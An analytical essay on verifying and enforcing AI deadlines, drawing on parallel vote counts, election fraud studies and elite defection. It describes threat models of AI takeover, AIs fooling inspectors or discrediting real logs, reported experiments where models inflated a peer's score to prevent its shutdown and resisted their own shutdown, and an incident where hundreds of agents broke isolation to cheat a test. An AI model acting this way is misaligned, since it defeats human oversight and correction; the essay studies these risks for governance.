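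Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. One suggested limit is a 60- to 90-day wait before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The wait would apply to every model, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem. It could give regulators time to intervene, especially if the government also had the power to block training or releases, as Amodei suggests.

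David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than startups can. If he is right about the costs, the plan could divide small companies from large ones. An AI trying to prevent a common deadline could help small companies argue against the deadline, and much of what the AI told them would be true.

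Setting dates in advance also works only if people do it early enough. Once hospitals and banks depended on a system, officials would be under pressure to renew its permission whatever the reviewers found. Refusing a renewal would be an inconvenience while the system had only influence, but once it could use force, people might be unable to enforce the deadline unless they had some other way to stop it.

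A deadline would also have to bind everyone who could keep the system running. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China, but he considers stopping or pausing AI development unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China would allow. He recommends pausing as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown.

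Such a pause would be a conspicuous first move, but it would work as a focal point only if China expected other countries to join and preferred joining to racing ahead. If China preferred to race, it would see an American pause as a chance to catch up. Lifland allows for this by proposing that the United States resume development, as slowly as it safely can, if negotiations fail.

Each party would also need to know whether the others were complying. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A fixed date would give an AI time to prepare for inspectors, much as rulers learned to rig elections well before the vote. Governments could reduce this problem by announcing the date of their decision but not the dates of the inspections before it.

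Finally, people have to respond the first time someone misses a deadline. In one of Fearon's models, citizens turn out against a ruler partly because they know that once they let an offence pass, nobody will expect the others to act next time, and the ruler can take everything. An AI, or a company that wanted to keep running one, might therefore test an agreement with a breach that seemed too small to be worth a fight.

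This is a reason to begin with a rule that governments can enforce, such as an expiry date for a system that few people depend on. They may soon have a chance to agree on one, since Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

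## Could rival groups share a trusted record of what an AI is doing?

A deadline for switching off an AI works only if people can agree whether someone has missed it. Rival governments would have reason to distrust each other's reports, much as parties in an unfair election distrust the official result. Opposition parties have sometimes responded by counting the votes themselves.

### How a parallel count works

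A parallel count begins at the polling station. When voting ends, officials count the ballots in front of witnesses from the competing parties and enter the totals on a tally sheet, which the officials and witnesses sign. Each witness leaves with a copy or a photograph and sends the figures to a headquarters, where staff add them up. If the election commission later announces a different result, the opposition can show the sheets.

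The organisers can collect every sheet or draw a random sample of polling stations. For a sample, the margin of error in a candidate's share of the vote is roughly

1.96 × σ / √n,

where n is the number of stations and σ, the standard deviation, measures how much the candidate's share varies between stations. The estimate will fall within this margin in about 95 of 100 samples. Suppose that stations are about equal in size and σ is 20 percentage points. A sample of 100 stations then has a margin of 3.9 points, and a sample of 1,000 has a margin of 1.2. With 1,000 stations, a candidate at 53 percent has almost certainly won a two-way race, but one at 50.5 percent may have lost.

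If each station had 300 voters, those 1,000 stations would cover 300,000 people, and a random poll that large would have a margin of error of only 0.2 points. The station sample has a larger margin because neighbours tend to vote alike, so 300 votes from one station give less information than 300 votes from all over the country.

The formula also assumes that stations are missing at random, which wasn't true of Namfrel's tally in the Philippines. Collecting more sheets from other stations doesn't correct the resulting error.

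Collecting results sheets from every polling station takes more volunteers than collecting a sample, but it lets people check individual stations. Callen and Long (2015) point out in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* that sampled counts don't allow this. Even if some sheets are missing, a full collection can settle the result if the leader's margin is larger than the number of registered voters at the missing stations.

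### Warning officials about the photographs

Callen and Long studied fraud that happens after the count, while officials combine the result sheets. In Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, staff were supposed to post each station's results outside the polling centre. Copies then went through provincial and national offices for about a month. The researchers photographed the posted sheets and compared them with the figures the election commission later put online. The numbers had changed at 78 percent of the stations they could compare. In one case, the posted sheet listed votes for several candidates, while the copy in Kabul listed none.

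They also ran an experiment at 471 polling centres in 19 provincial capitals to test whether officials and candidates would cheat less if they knew about the photographs. On election day, staff delivered a letter to the managers of 238 randomly chosen centres, warning that researchers would photograph the sheets the next day and look for changes. The other managers got no warning, and officials could not tell which of the remaining centres the researchers would visit.

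Candidates' agents stole or damaged election materials at 18.9 percent of the centres without a letter and 8.1 percent of those with one. The letter also cut the votes of the best-connected candidates by about a quarter, from roughly 21 to 15 per station. Cheats don't seem to have simply moved to nearby stations, because these candidates also got fewer votes at stations within a kilometre of a centre that had received a letter.

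The direct evidence on altered sheets is weaker. Many sheets had never been posted or had disappeared, so Callen and Long could photograph only 20 percent of them at centres with a letter and 15 percent at the others. After adjusting for the missing sheets, they couldn't rule out that the letter had no effect on alterations. Their study also covered only relatively safe cities. Still, the operation cost just over $100,000, while the largest foreign observer mission spent about $10 million and reached about 85 centres.

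A record can therefore do some good before anyone reads it. A company that knew a rival held copies of its AI's activity logs would have less reason to alter the originals. It is less clear whether knowing about the copies would also restrain the AI. The Afghan letter worked on people who had something to lose from exposure, and an AI would be in that position only if exposure was likely to lead to a shutdown.

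### Venezuela, 2024

Venezuela's opposition ran one of the most complete parallel counts on record, but its candidate didn't take office. María Corina Machado won the opposition's presidential primary, but ruling-party loyalists barred her from the ballot. She backed Edmundo González, a retired diplomat, against President Nicolás Maduro.

Venezuela's voting system made a parallel count unusually practical, as Kronick (2024) explains in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*. A voter chooses a candidate on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a paper receipt, which the voter checks and drops into a box. After the last vote, the machine prints a tally sheet (*acta*) with a code that a phone can read, and only then transmits its results to the electoral council. Poll workers must also open about half the boxes and count the receipts by hand, although one experienced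 journalist thought the true figure was closer to 30 percent.

Each candidate is allowed a witness at every voting machine, and each witness can keep a copy of the sheet. But ABC News' *Little-known paper sheets are key to declaring victory in Venezuela's election* reports that coordinators at voting centres, some of whom also hand out subsidised food, have kept opposition witnesses out.

The opposition expected the council to withhold the detailed results or invent them, so it organised hundreds of thousands of volunteers before the vote on 28 July. Witnesses were to photograph the code on each sheet, send it through an app and take the paper to a local office for scanning. Around midnight the council declared that Maduro had won with 51.2 percent. By then, the Miami Herald reported, volunteers were taking copies of more than 24,500 sheets to scanning centres. The next evening Machado announced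 that the sheets showed González had won, and the opposition opened a website where voters could enter their national identity number and see the sheet from their voting machine.

The table compares the council's second, fuller announcement with the opposition's figures. The council's figures come from *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024), a report by the Colombian election observers MOE, and the opposition's come from Kronick.

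| | Electoral council, 2 August | Opposition's tally sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 96.87% of sheets | 82.8% of machines |
| González | 5,326,104 (43.2%) | 7,303,480 (67.1%) |
| Maduro | 6,408,844 (52.0%) | 3,316,142 (30.5%) |
| Evidence published | National totals only | Scans and a spreadsheet |

The missing machines could not have changed the winner. González led by 3.99 million votes on the sheets, and only 3.27 million voters were registered at the missing machines. Even if all of those voters had voted for Maduro, González would have won by five points.

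Associated Press reporters checked the sheets independently for *AP review of Venezuela opposition-provided vote tallies casts doubt* (2024). They decoded almost 24,000 images and found 6.89 million votes for González on 79 percent of the machines, about 1.5 million more than the council gave him in the whole country.

Maduro still kept the presidency. Global Voices' *Venezuela everything you need to know about the precious tally sheets* (2024) recounts that the electoral council accredited him as the winner while its website was offline. González went into exile in September, and Maduro took the oath for a third term in January 2025. The tally sheets had shown who won, but the council, the courts and the army answered to Maduro, and not enough of their members broke with him.

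The 2021 election for governor of the state of Barinas had been a warning of this. The opposition's sheets showed that its candidate had won, and the electoral council itself accepted them. The Supreme Court then declared him ineligible for office.

The United States toppled Maduro around the start of 2026. But his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as interim president, even though Washington had recognised González as the winner in 2024. Rodríguez was supposed to serve for 90 days but was still in office in late October, when Machado came home to a crowd of tens of thousands, according to i24NEWS's *Machado returns to Venezuela after 10 months abroad* (2026). Rodríguez then promised an election under a renewed electoral authority, Martinez reported in *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date* (2026).

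The American government wants Delcy Rodríguez to declare the presidency vacant in 2027, according to RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026), and Machado expects a presidential election that year. Both women were campaigning by 7 December, but there was still no timetable. Cooperativa's *La desatada campaña presidencial de Delcy Rodríguez y Corina Machado* (2026) notes that the United States, which in practice directs the process, had not yet given its approval. The winner of the last presidential election, held more than two years earlier, has never governed.

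### Why the sheets were hard to fake

Maduro's government called the opposition's sheets fabrications. Kronick's rebuttal doesn't require trusting the opposition, because Maduro's witnesses could keep copies too, and anyone with a sheet showing different numbers had a strong incentive to publish it. By late August 2024, Kronick knew of no credible rival sheet.

A forgery is harder to hide when there are many witnesses. Suppose 1,000 government witnesses had held sheets that contradicted the opposition's, and each had only a 1 percent chance of coming forward. If they decided independently, the chance of all 1,000 staying silent would be about 1 in 23,000. Maduro's witnesses would also have been helping their own side by speaking up, whereas an opposition witness who knew about a forgery might have kept quiet out of loyalty.

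The physical evidence also came from several sources. On election night people filmed poll workers reading results aloud. *More Evidence Backs the Election Results Published by the Venezuelan Opposition* (Caracas Chronicles, 2024) reported that these figures mostly matched the website and attributed many of the small discrepancies to human error. Officials also held the hand-count forms, which poll workers fill in with a pen and all the witnesses sign. Kronick thought these forms would be the best way to choose between two rival sets of sheets if the government produced its own. By publishing so soon, the opposition had made it harder for the government to produce a rival set, because thousands of people had already seen the originals.

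The autocratic government built the system so good at exposing it. Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, introduced the machines in 2004. In Kronick's account, he had a real majority and wanted to protect it from false accusations of fraud. The system also protected Maduro in 2013, when he won by 1.5 points. His opponent complained, and the council counted all the paper receipts and found that they matched.

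That suggests setting up shared records of what an AI is doing while companies and governments expect the records to show they did nothing wrong, since they may then accept independent logging and inspection. Once one of them has something to hide, it has a reason to refuse.

### A vote and an intention

Both sides in Venezuela agreed on what a vote was and disagreed only about how many each candidate had received. Governments arguing about an AI would often disagree about what to measure. They might all accept a log showing that an AI had sent a certain message, then argue about whether the AI was lying, mistaken or following a badly written instruction.

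The AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests have already led to a small dispute of this kind over whether the test conditions were realistic. Experts may also disagree about whether a model that commits blackmail in a simulation is protecting itself or acting out the scenario its testers wrote.

Rival groups can't yet settle such arguments by examining the software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine how a model behaves. Researchers can sometimes link features of the weights to particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can say with certainty why a model made a given choice or how it would act in a very different situation.

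Sampling is also less helpful with an AI. An election depends on totals, so observers can learn a lot from a thousand typical polling stations. The danger from an AI may lie in one rare act. If an AI did something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, inspectors who read 1,000 random conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. They would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance. These figures assume that inspectors would recognise the act as harmful and that the AI behaved no differently when it expected an inspection.

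Governments could avoid some of these arguments by setting limits on things that inspectors can count, whatever they think of a system's goals.

### Counting chips

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that takes this approach, with a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their agreement would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Several well-known models had already passed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

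To enforce the limits, governments would count the specialised chips that do this work. They would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies make them. Inspectors would then monitor what the chips did, starting with whether they were training a new model or running an old one.

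A hypothetical chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second would take 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to reach the upper limit on training. A hundred such chips would take about four months, and a thousand would take less than twelve days, so a government could break the rule with a fairly small hidden stock. Scher and colleagues say that training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide, but inspectors would need a nearly complete count of chips to enforce the limit itself.

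The United States and China could each check compliance for themselves, much as Maduro and González each had witnesses at the voting machines. Neither would have to take the other's word or rely entirely on an international body that the other might influence.

The questions people would ask about an AI range from simple counts to difficult inferences.

| Question | Possible evidence | What would remain uncertain |
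|---|---|---|
| How many chips are here? | A physical count, sales records | Whether there are more elsewhere |
| How much training took place? | Number of chips, running time, electricity use | What else the chips were doing |
| Is this the model that testers examined? | A comparison of the two files | Whether other versions are running |
| What did it do? | Logs, and records kept by the people it dealt with | Whether the logs are complete |
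| What is it trying to achieve? | Tests, study of its weights | How to interpret the results |

Chip counts would mostly answer the first two questions. They could show that nobody was training a larger model, but a dangerous model that already existed would keep running, because the agreement lets people go on using current AI. The limit would also mean less each year, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations, whereas a vote counts the same in every election.

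To slow this down, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and inspectors would enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers. The ban brings back some of the trouble with intentions, since experts could disagree about where a line of research was heading. They concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. In 2025, they thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective.

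### Joint tests and incident reports

Governments could learn more about a model's behaviour by testing it together. In 2024, American and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release. But the two countries are close allies, and a third government would find their agreement less persuasive than agreement between rivals.

The Venezuelan system suggests a way to involve rivals. Institutes in several countries could agree on a set of tests and a scoring method, run the tests separately on identical copies of a model, and publish their raw results on the same day. None could then adjust its results to match or contradict the others'. If one institute reported very different numbers, the rest could repeat its tests. The institutes would then have a shared set of results, though they might still disagree about what those results implied.

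Developers would object that giving a model to a rival country's institute could reveal trade secrets or make the model easier to steal. The institutes might therefore have to work at a shared site. Testers could also use the model to find weaknesses in their rivals' computer systems. A test that covered only agreed tasks would be safer to share but would reveal less.

Incident reports provide evidence from ordinary use, but the company that runs a system often knows the most about what went wrong and has the most to lose by reporting it. Relying on that company alone is like having only the government's witness at a polling station. Requiring separate reports from the customer, the data centre's owner and anyone harmed would add people with different interests. The number of reports would still be a poor measure of danger, because a company that looks hard for problems will report more of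 them than one that doesn't. Governments that punished high numbers would discourage companies from looking.

### Calling real evidence fake

Inspectors would probably want AI systems to help produce the record by reading millions of log entries, translating interviews and summarising findings, because people couldn't do it all in time. Giving this work to the AI under suspicion, or to one that shared its goals, would be a bit like letting Maduro's electoral council add up the opposition's tally sheets. The AI could leave things out or describe the same finding differently to each government.

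The AI might only need to make people doubt a genuine record. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gets from dismissing real evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 Americans in total, on how politicians benefit from it. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive. Some then read a statement from the politician falsely calling the story misinformation. In most of the experiments, others saw no response.

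The false claim worked against written reports. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read the false claim. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. Against video, the claim failed in three of four comparisons. Any advantage it had over a plain denial was also not statistically reliable, so politicians may not need to invoke fake news to benefit from lying.

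Those experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, before realistic AI video became common. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a different result from early 2024. The researchers showed 182 people in Germany a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI). On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the first politician scored 4.4 after the false claim and 3.0 after the apology. The second scored 4.1 after the false claim and 3.0 after the apology.

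The study by Grohmann and colleagues suggests that people can doubt a genuine video when the person in it gives them a reason, but it doesn't show that video has lost its power. It had no group that saw the video without a response, and an apology for being drunk at work may itself make someone look like a bad leader. Only about a sixth of the difference came from people thinking the video was fake. The participants were mostly students, judging politicians they had probably never heard of.

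An AI could keep governments from uniting without convincing all of them that a record was fake. A government that profited from the AI might welcome an excuse to keep using it. Others might believe the record but hesitate to act because they weren't sure their partners did. More than three weeks after Venezuela's election, the governments of Brazil, Colombia and Mexico had not taken a position on who won, although Kronick thought the evidence that González had won was overwhelming.

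### Checks that don't depend on the AI

Some evidence would be hard for an AI to corrupt while it could still only influence people. Inspectors from rival countries could count the chips in a building together, sign a paper record of the count and each take a copy home. A large data centre needs a lot of electricity, so governments could install meters that the AI couldn't access and read them in person. Former employees could give evidence face to face to investigators from more than one country.

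Digital evidence would be more useful if rivals held copies from the start. A company could send its logs each day to several organisations that distrusted one another, and they could detect a later change to one copy by comparing it with the others. Comparing copies wouldn't reveal entries that were false from the beginning. The organisations could look for those by checking a random sample against outside records, such as a bank's record of a payment, just as poll workers in Venezuela check voting machines against paper receipts.

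People would also need to practise using the method before a crisis. Venezuelan parties had used the same kind of tally sheet for twenty years, so voters and journalists knew what a real one looked like. A method that governments first tried during a crisis would be much easier to dismiss as a trick.

These checks would weaken as people came to depend on the AI. If it ran the power grid, for example, inspectors would have to make sure their meters didn't rely on the AI. Even a reliable meter could show only that a data centre was still running after its deadline. Somebody with access to the building would still have to be willing to shut it down.

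## Who could defect from an AI?

Elite defection often decides whether a ruler who has lost an election leaves. A technician with access to the data center running the AI would face much the same choice as an army officer in Manila in February 1986. Both would have orders to keep things running and would want to know what their colleagues planned to do.

### Why insiders leave

A ruler can do very little alone. Other people have to announce false vote totals, sign arrest warrants and drive the tanks, and any of them can refuse. But refusing alone is dangerous, so an insider's loyalty depends heavily on whether he expects the ruler to stay in power.

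Suppose an official who stays loyal keeps a post worth 10 if the ruler survives and gets nothing if the ruler falls. An official who leaves goes to prison, a loss of 10, if the ruler survives, but gets a post worth 6 in the next government if the ruler falls. If p is the chance that the ruler falls, leaving is the better choice when

6p − 10(1 − p) > 10(1 − p),

which means that p has to be above 0.77. An official who hates the ruler and gives him a 60 percent chance of falling will still stay. If the opposition could get the official safely abroad, so that he lost his post but avoided prison, he would leave once p passed 0.63.

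Each departure also raises p for everyone who remains. Suppose a ruler depends on six officials. The first is angry enough to leave alone, the second will leave once one other person has gone, the third once two have, and so on, so all six leave. Suppose instead that the ruler had raised the second official's salary, so that she waited for two departures rather than one. The first official leaves, nobody follows, and the ruler looks secure, although five of the six officials feel the same as before.

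The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this kind of threshold model famous in 1978. It helps explain why a ruler's fall often surprises people, since officials have good reason to hide how close they are to leaving.

Defections can cascade, at least among voters, who risk much less by defecting than generals do. In *Who Defects?*, Hale and Colton used repeated surveys of the same Russians between 2008 and 2012, as support for Vladimir Putin's party, United Russia, was falling. Some people stopped supporting it because they had changed their minds, and others because they saw people around them leaving. The first to leave tended to be younger and less exposed to pressure to fit in. They also had less information of their own, so early defectors needn't be the people who know most.

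Reuter and Szakonyi (2019) studied 4,291 ruling-party candidates in Russia for *Elite Defection under Autocracy*. They argue that insiders leave when they become unsure that the regime will keep rewarding them. Defections were more common where the regime shared power with the opposition, restricted access to the spoils or lacked formal institutions. Candidates with a personal following or business connections were the most likely to leave, because they could have a political career without the party.

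A ruler therefore can't guard against every threat at once. Co-opting opponents makes a revolt less likely, but it uses up posts and favours that insiders expected to receive.

### Sri Lanka, 2014–15

On 20 November 2014 President Mahinda Rajapaksa of Sri Lanka called an early election and said he would seek an unprecedented third term. He still had wide public support, according to DW's *Election challenge* (2014). His opponents had been arguing for weeks over a common candidate, and a commentator in the Colombo Telegraph accused the government of doing all it could to confuse them.

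The next day, Maithripala Sirisena, the health minister and general secretary of Rajapaksa's own party, resigned and announced that he would run for the opposition. DW's *Rajapaksa rival emerges* (2014) reported that three other ministers left too. The Election Commission set the vote for 8 January.

Sirisena complained that "one family has taken control of the economy, power and the party". He was objecting to dictatorship, but his complaint also fits Reuter and Szakonyi's finding about insiders who are losing their share of the spoils. The Tamil Guardian reported that he promised to abolish the executive presidency within 100 days. This may have made it easier for other ambitious politicians to support him, since he was offering to give up most of the power they would be helping him win.

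Sirisena beat President Rajapaksa by 6,217,162 votes to 5,768,090, or 51.3 percent to 47.6, in figures from SATP, a database on conflict in South Asia. Rajapaksa would have won if about 225,000 of Sirisena's voters, fewer than one in fifty of everyone who cast a valid vote, had chosen him instead. Rajapaksa conceded, and Sirisena took the oath the same day, with the leader of the main opposition party as his prime minister, according to DW's *Sri Lankans vote for change* (2015).

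Rajapaksa could easily replace Maithripala Sirisena as health minister, but it was much harder to replace the voters who followed Sirisena to the opposition. *Sri Lankan Presidential Election at a Glance* (Kelegama, 2015) notes that no sitting president had lost before, and that Sirisena made substantial inroads among Sinhalese Buddhists, the majority group from which Rajapaksa drew his support. An opposition politician with the same programme might have struggled to win them over. But the margin was so narrow that many other things could also have decided the result.

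Sirisena's break with Rajapaksa didn't last. Parliament reduced the president's powers in 2015 but kept the office, and in 2018 Sirisena dismissed his prime minister and appointed Rajapaksa, who held the post until the courts intervened.

### People who knowingly help the AI

A misaligned AI at the stage of influence would need people, much as Rajapaksa needed ministers. None of the research on defection concerns AI, so applying it here is an inference.

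Some people might help a manipulative AI knowing roughly what it was. An executive could shield it from scrutiny because it made him rich, or an official could pass it secrets in return for advice. If they defected, they could withhold their signatures, their money and their access to other people. They could also tell investigators what the AI had asked them to do, which might matter more than anything they withheld.

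The best reason for an AI's human helpers to leave is that they, like a host government, couldn't rely on the promises of an AI that was growing more powerful. If Reuter and Szakonyi's findings carry over, the helpers most likely to leave for this reason would be those with a career and a fortune of their own. An AI would do better to choose people who had neither, and it could make them more dependent over time.

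Helpers would need protection from prosecution. Competition authorities in many countries offer immunity to the first member of a price-fixing ring who confesses, so every member has to wonder whether another already has. Governments could make the same offer to an AI's helpers. Immunity would also weaken blackmail, because the AI could no longer send a helper to prison by releasing a record of his crimes, though the record could still ruin his marriage or reputation.

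A cascade of defections would be harder to start among an AI's helpers than in an army. Filipino officers knew who their fellow officers were and could hear on the radio that some had changed sides. An AI could deal with each helper separately, so that none of them knew how many others there were or noticed when one left. Investigators would then have to publicise defections, which would also warn the AI. And a helper who believed that machines ought to replace people wouldn't want immunity.

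### The company's staff

Most of the people who could stop an AI wouldn't think of themselves as its helpers. The engineers, security staff and managers at the company that runs it can withhold their work and passwords, and they may be the first to notice that something is wrong, as they are in the Agent-4 scenario.

Staff at an AI company have shown that they can act together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. Each employee risked little by signing, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs and they could see how many others had signed.

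But those employees were defending the company's leader and, in many cases, the value of their shares. Staff who wanted to shut down the company's best product would be acting against both the leader and their own shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that meant they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

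Staff who left would therefore gain mostly safety, which everyone else would share, including colleagues who kept quiet. They would need someone to replace their lost income, legal protection for disclosing confidential work, and a regulator able to understand what they disclosed. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Such a law helps employees who have documents more than those who have only a suspicion, and early evidence about an AI's intentions may be no more than a suspicion.

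Researchers' leverage will also shrink if AI does more of the research each year, because a walkout would delay the next model less and less.

### Governments that host it

A government hosting the AI in its data centres could cut off the electricity, seize the machines and expel the company that serviced them. It could also give other governments its records of what the AI had done. In the scenario, Agent-4's hosts have all these options early on, when they use it only for low-stakes tasks, but far fewer once it is choosing targets for their drones.

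A host that expected the AI to betray it eventually would gain by leaving, but it would lose useful services at once. Suppose that leaving would cost a country 5 units in the first year, while it found another system and retrained its officials, and that staying carried a 10 percent risk of losing 40 units to a betrayal. The expected loss from staying is 4, so the country stays. If other governments offered to cover even a third of the cost of switching, the country would pay only about 3.3 and would do better to leave.

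In the scenario, the United States aims its offer at countries still deciding whether to take Agent-4. A country that has already taken it would need help switching, and might also need protection from its neighbours. If Pakistan gave up the AI while India kept it, Pakistan might be less secure than if both had kept it. The two would have to give it up at the same time, with inspectors from each able to see the other's data centres shut down.

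Threats could discourage defection. A government that expected sanctions for having hosted the AI would have less to gain from giving it up, so an amnesty with a deadline would probably attract more defectors than a promise to punish every collaborator.

### Other AI systems

Another AI could also defect. It might know more than any human about what a misaligned system was planning, and it could tell people or refuse to take part.

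One misaligned AI might defect from another because the two may want different things, and each may doubt that the other will share power after a takeover. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner put their chance of success at 10 percent. If they planned to split the world equally, and each valued resources in proportion to their amount, the plan would be worth 5 percent of the world to each. A human promise of more than 5 percent would be better for either AI if it was certain people would keep their word. If it thought there was only an even chance they would, people would have to offer more than 10 percent.

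Each AI would also have a reason to inform first, because people would have little need to reward a second informer for the same information. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris explored such bargains in *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025). They argued that developers should consider offering rewards to misaligned AIs that are still too weak to take over, in exchange for honest work or an admission of their real goals.

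An AI that accepted an offer to inform on its partners would need protection from them, because they might sabotage it, and from humans, who might delete it once they knew what it was. It would also have trouble believing the offer, because researchers routinely put models in invented situations to see how they behave, and a message promising a reward for a confession would look a lot like another test. A developer could build a reputation for keeping its word by honoring small promises to its models over several years, but it would have to start well before it needed one to inform.

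The opposing argument is that AIs would cooperate more easily than people do, especially if they were copies. Copies of one model have the same training and may have the same goals, in which case none gains by informing on the rest. Each can also predict the others well by asking what it would do in their place, whereas a human conspirator has to worry that a partner is secretly less committed than he is. Identical copies in identical situations would tend to reach the same decision, so either nearly all would inform or nearly none would.

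Suppose each AI had a 1 percent chance of informing. If 300 AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one informed would be about 95 percent, but if they were perfect copies in the same situation, it would still be 1 percent. Building AIs on very different designs, as Goldstein suggests, would make their decisions more independent. But different AIs may still share an interest in escaping human control, as Agent-4 and its Chinese partner do.

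### What models have done so far

Models sometimes inform on people. In 2025 Anthropic used an automated testing tool called Petri to put many models in fictional companies where they came across wrongdoing, and some tried to report it unprompted. They occasionally tried to report even harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets, as supposed wrongdoing.

They seem less willing to act against other models. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave eight models from American and Chinese companies routine tasks that, if done honestly, would lead to another AI's shutdown. The models learned only how the other AI had behaved towards them in the past, and nobody told them to protect it. All eight protected it at least some of the time, for example by inflating its score. They did so even when it had been uncooperative, but much more often when it had been helpful,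 at rates of up to 99 percent in some tests. Models also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another AI was present.

The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be a general reluctance to harm others or "something resembling AI solidarity". The difference matters because a model reluctant to harm anyone might still inform on an AI that was about to hurt people, whereas one loyal to AIs would not.

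Other researchers then repeated some of the tests, replacing the AI that faced shutdown with a human employee who faced dismissal. The four models they compared protected the human about as much as the AI. This makes solidarity among AIs seem a less likely explanation, although leniency for any reason would be a problem in a model assigned to report on other models. The researchers also confirmed that models protected friendly colleagues more, but some of their rates differed considerably from the original ones.

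In July 2026, an unstaged incident occurred while OpenAI was testing thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer based largely on METR's investigation. At least twenty agents asked themselves whether they should join in this or other cheating. Three considered warning humans, but METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 tried to.

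If each agent had independently had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising the alarm, the chance of at least one warning would have been 70 percent. Their silence therefore fits with similar systems acting alike, although it also fits with independent agents each being extremely unlikely to speak up. Unlike these agents, Venezuela's rival witnesses had a reason to expose each other's cheating.

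Still, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and there is no sign that they planned to resist people in general. No one had offered them a reward for reporting the others, either. Nobody has yet tested the bargaining argument by making a believable offer to a model that stands to lose from a group's plan, in exchange for exposing it.

If AIs began to inform on other AIs, people would have to decide which of them to believe. A misaligned AI could accuse a trustworthy one, which would be an effective way to divide the governments that relied on each. People would do better to reward an AI for evidence they could check, such as the location of a hidden copy, than for its opinion of another system.

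### Removing the people who can refuse

An AI could avoid many of these risks by needing fewer people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument about human plotters. A leader who replaced his soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer have to win anyone over, so one person or a very small group could seize power even in an established democracy. The head of an AI company could also build systems that seemed to serve everyone but were secretly loyal to him.

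The plotters Forethought describes are people, but a misaligned AI could also benefit from the changes they make. If a president replaced his army's officers with software, whoever controlled the software would control the army, and that could be the AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is plotting. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want. Voters might keep all their formal rights, but a government that raised its revenue from AI companies and kept order with machines would have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Each step could be sensible on its own, since a ministry that refused to automate would be slower and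 more expensive than one that automated.

People lose their leverage well before the last person leaves. Suppose a government can function as long as 60 of its 100 departments obey orders, so 41 refusals would stop it. When people run every department, 41 percent of them have to refuse. If the government automates 30 departments, 41 of the remaining 70 have to refuse, or 59 percent. With 50 automated, the figure is 82 percent. With 60 automated, the government can function even if the other 40 all refuse.

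The government could also choose which departments to automate first. In the example of the six officials, replacing only the angriest one would prevent the cascade, because the others were all waiting for someone else to start.

Even so, a well-designed machine might refuse orders to fire on crowds more reliably than human soldiers, many of whom have obeyed them. Human officials also take bribes. But people could rely on the machine to refuse only if they could verify how it would respond to orders they had never tested, and nobody can currently do that by examining a model's weights.

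### Which posts would have to stay in human hands?

Unlike the departments in the example, real posts are not interchangeable, and a few people whose work everything else depends on may have more leverage than thousands of clerks. The table suggests in which posts a person's refusal to cooperate with an AI would matter most, and how those posts could lose their leverage while people still hold them.

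| Post | What a refusal could stop | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operators | The copies running in that building | Software controls the switches |
| Officials who approve new models | A more capable successor | The AI writes the only assessment they read |
| Officers who authorise force | Attacks on people who resist | They have seconds to review each target |
| Grid controllers | Electricity for the data centres | They can't run the grid without the AI |

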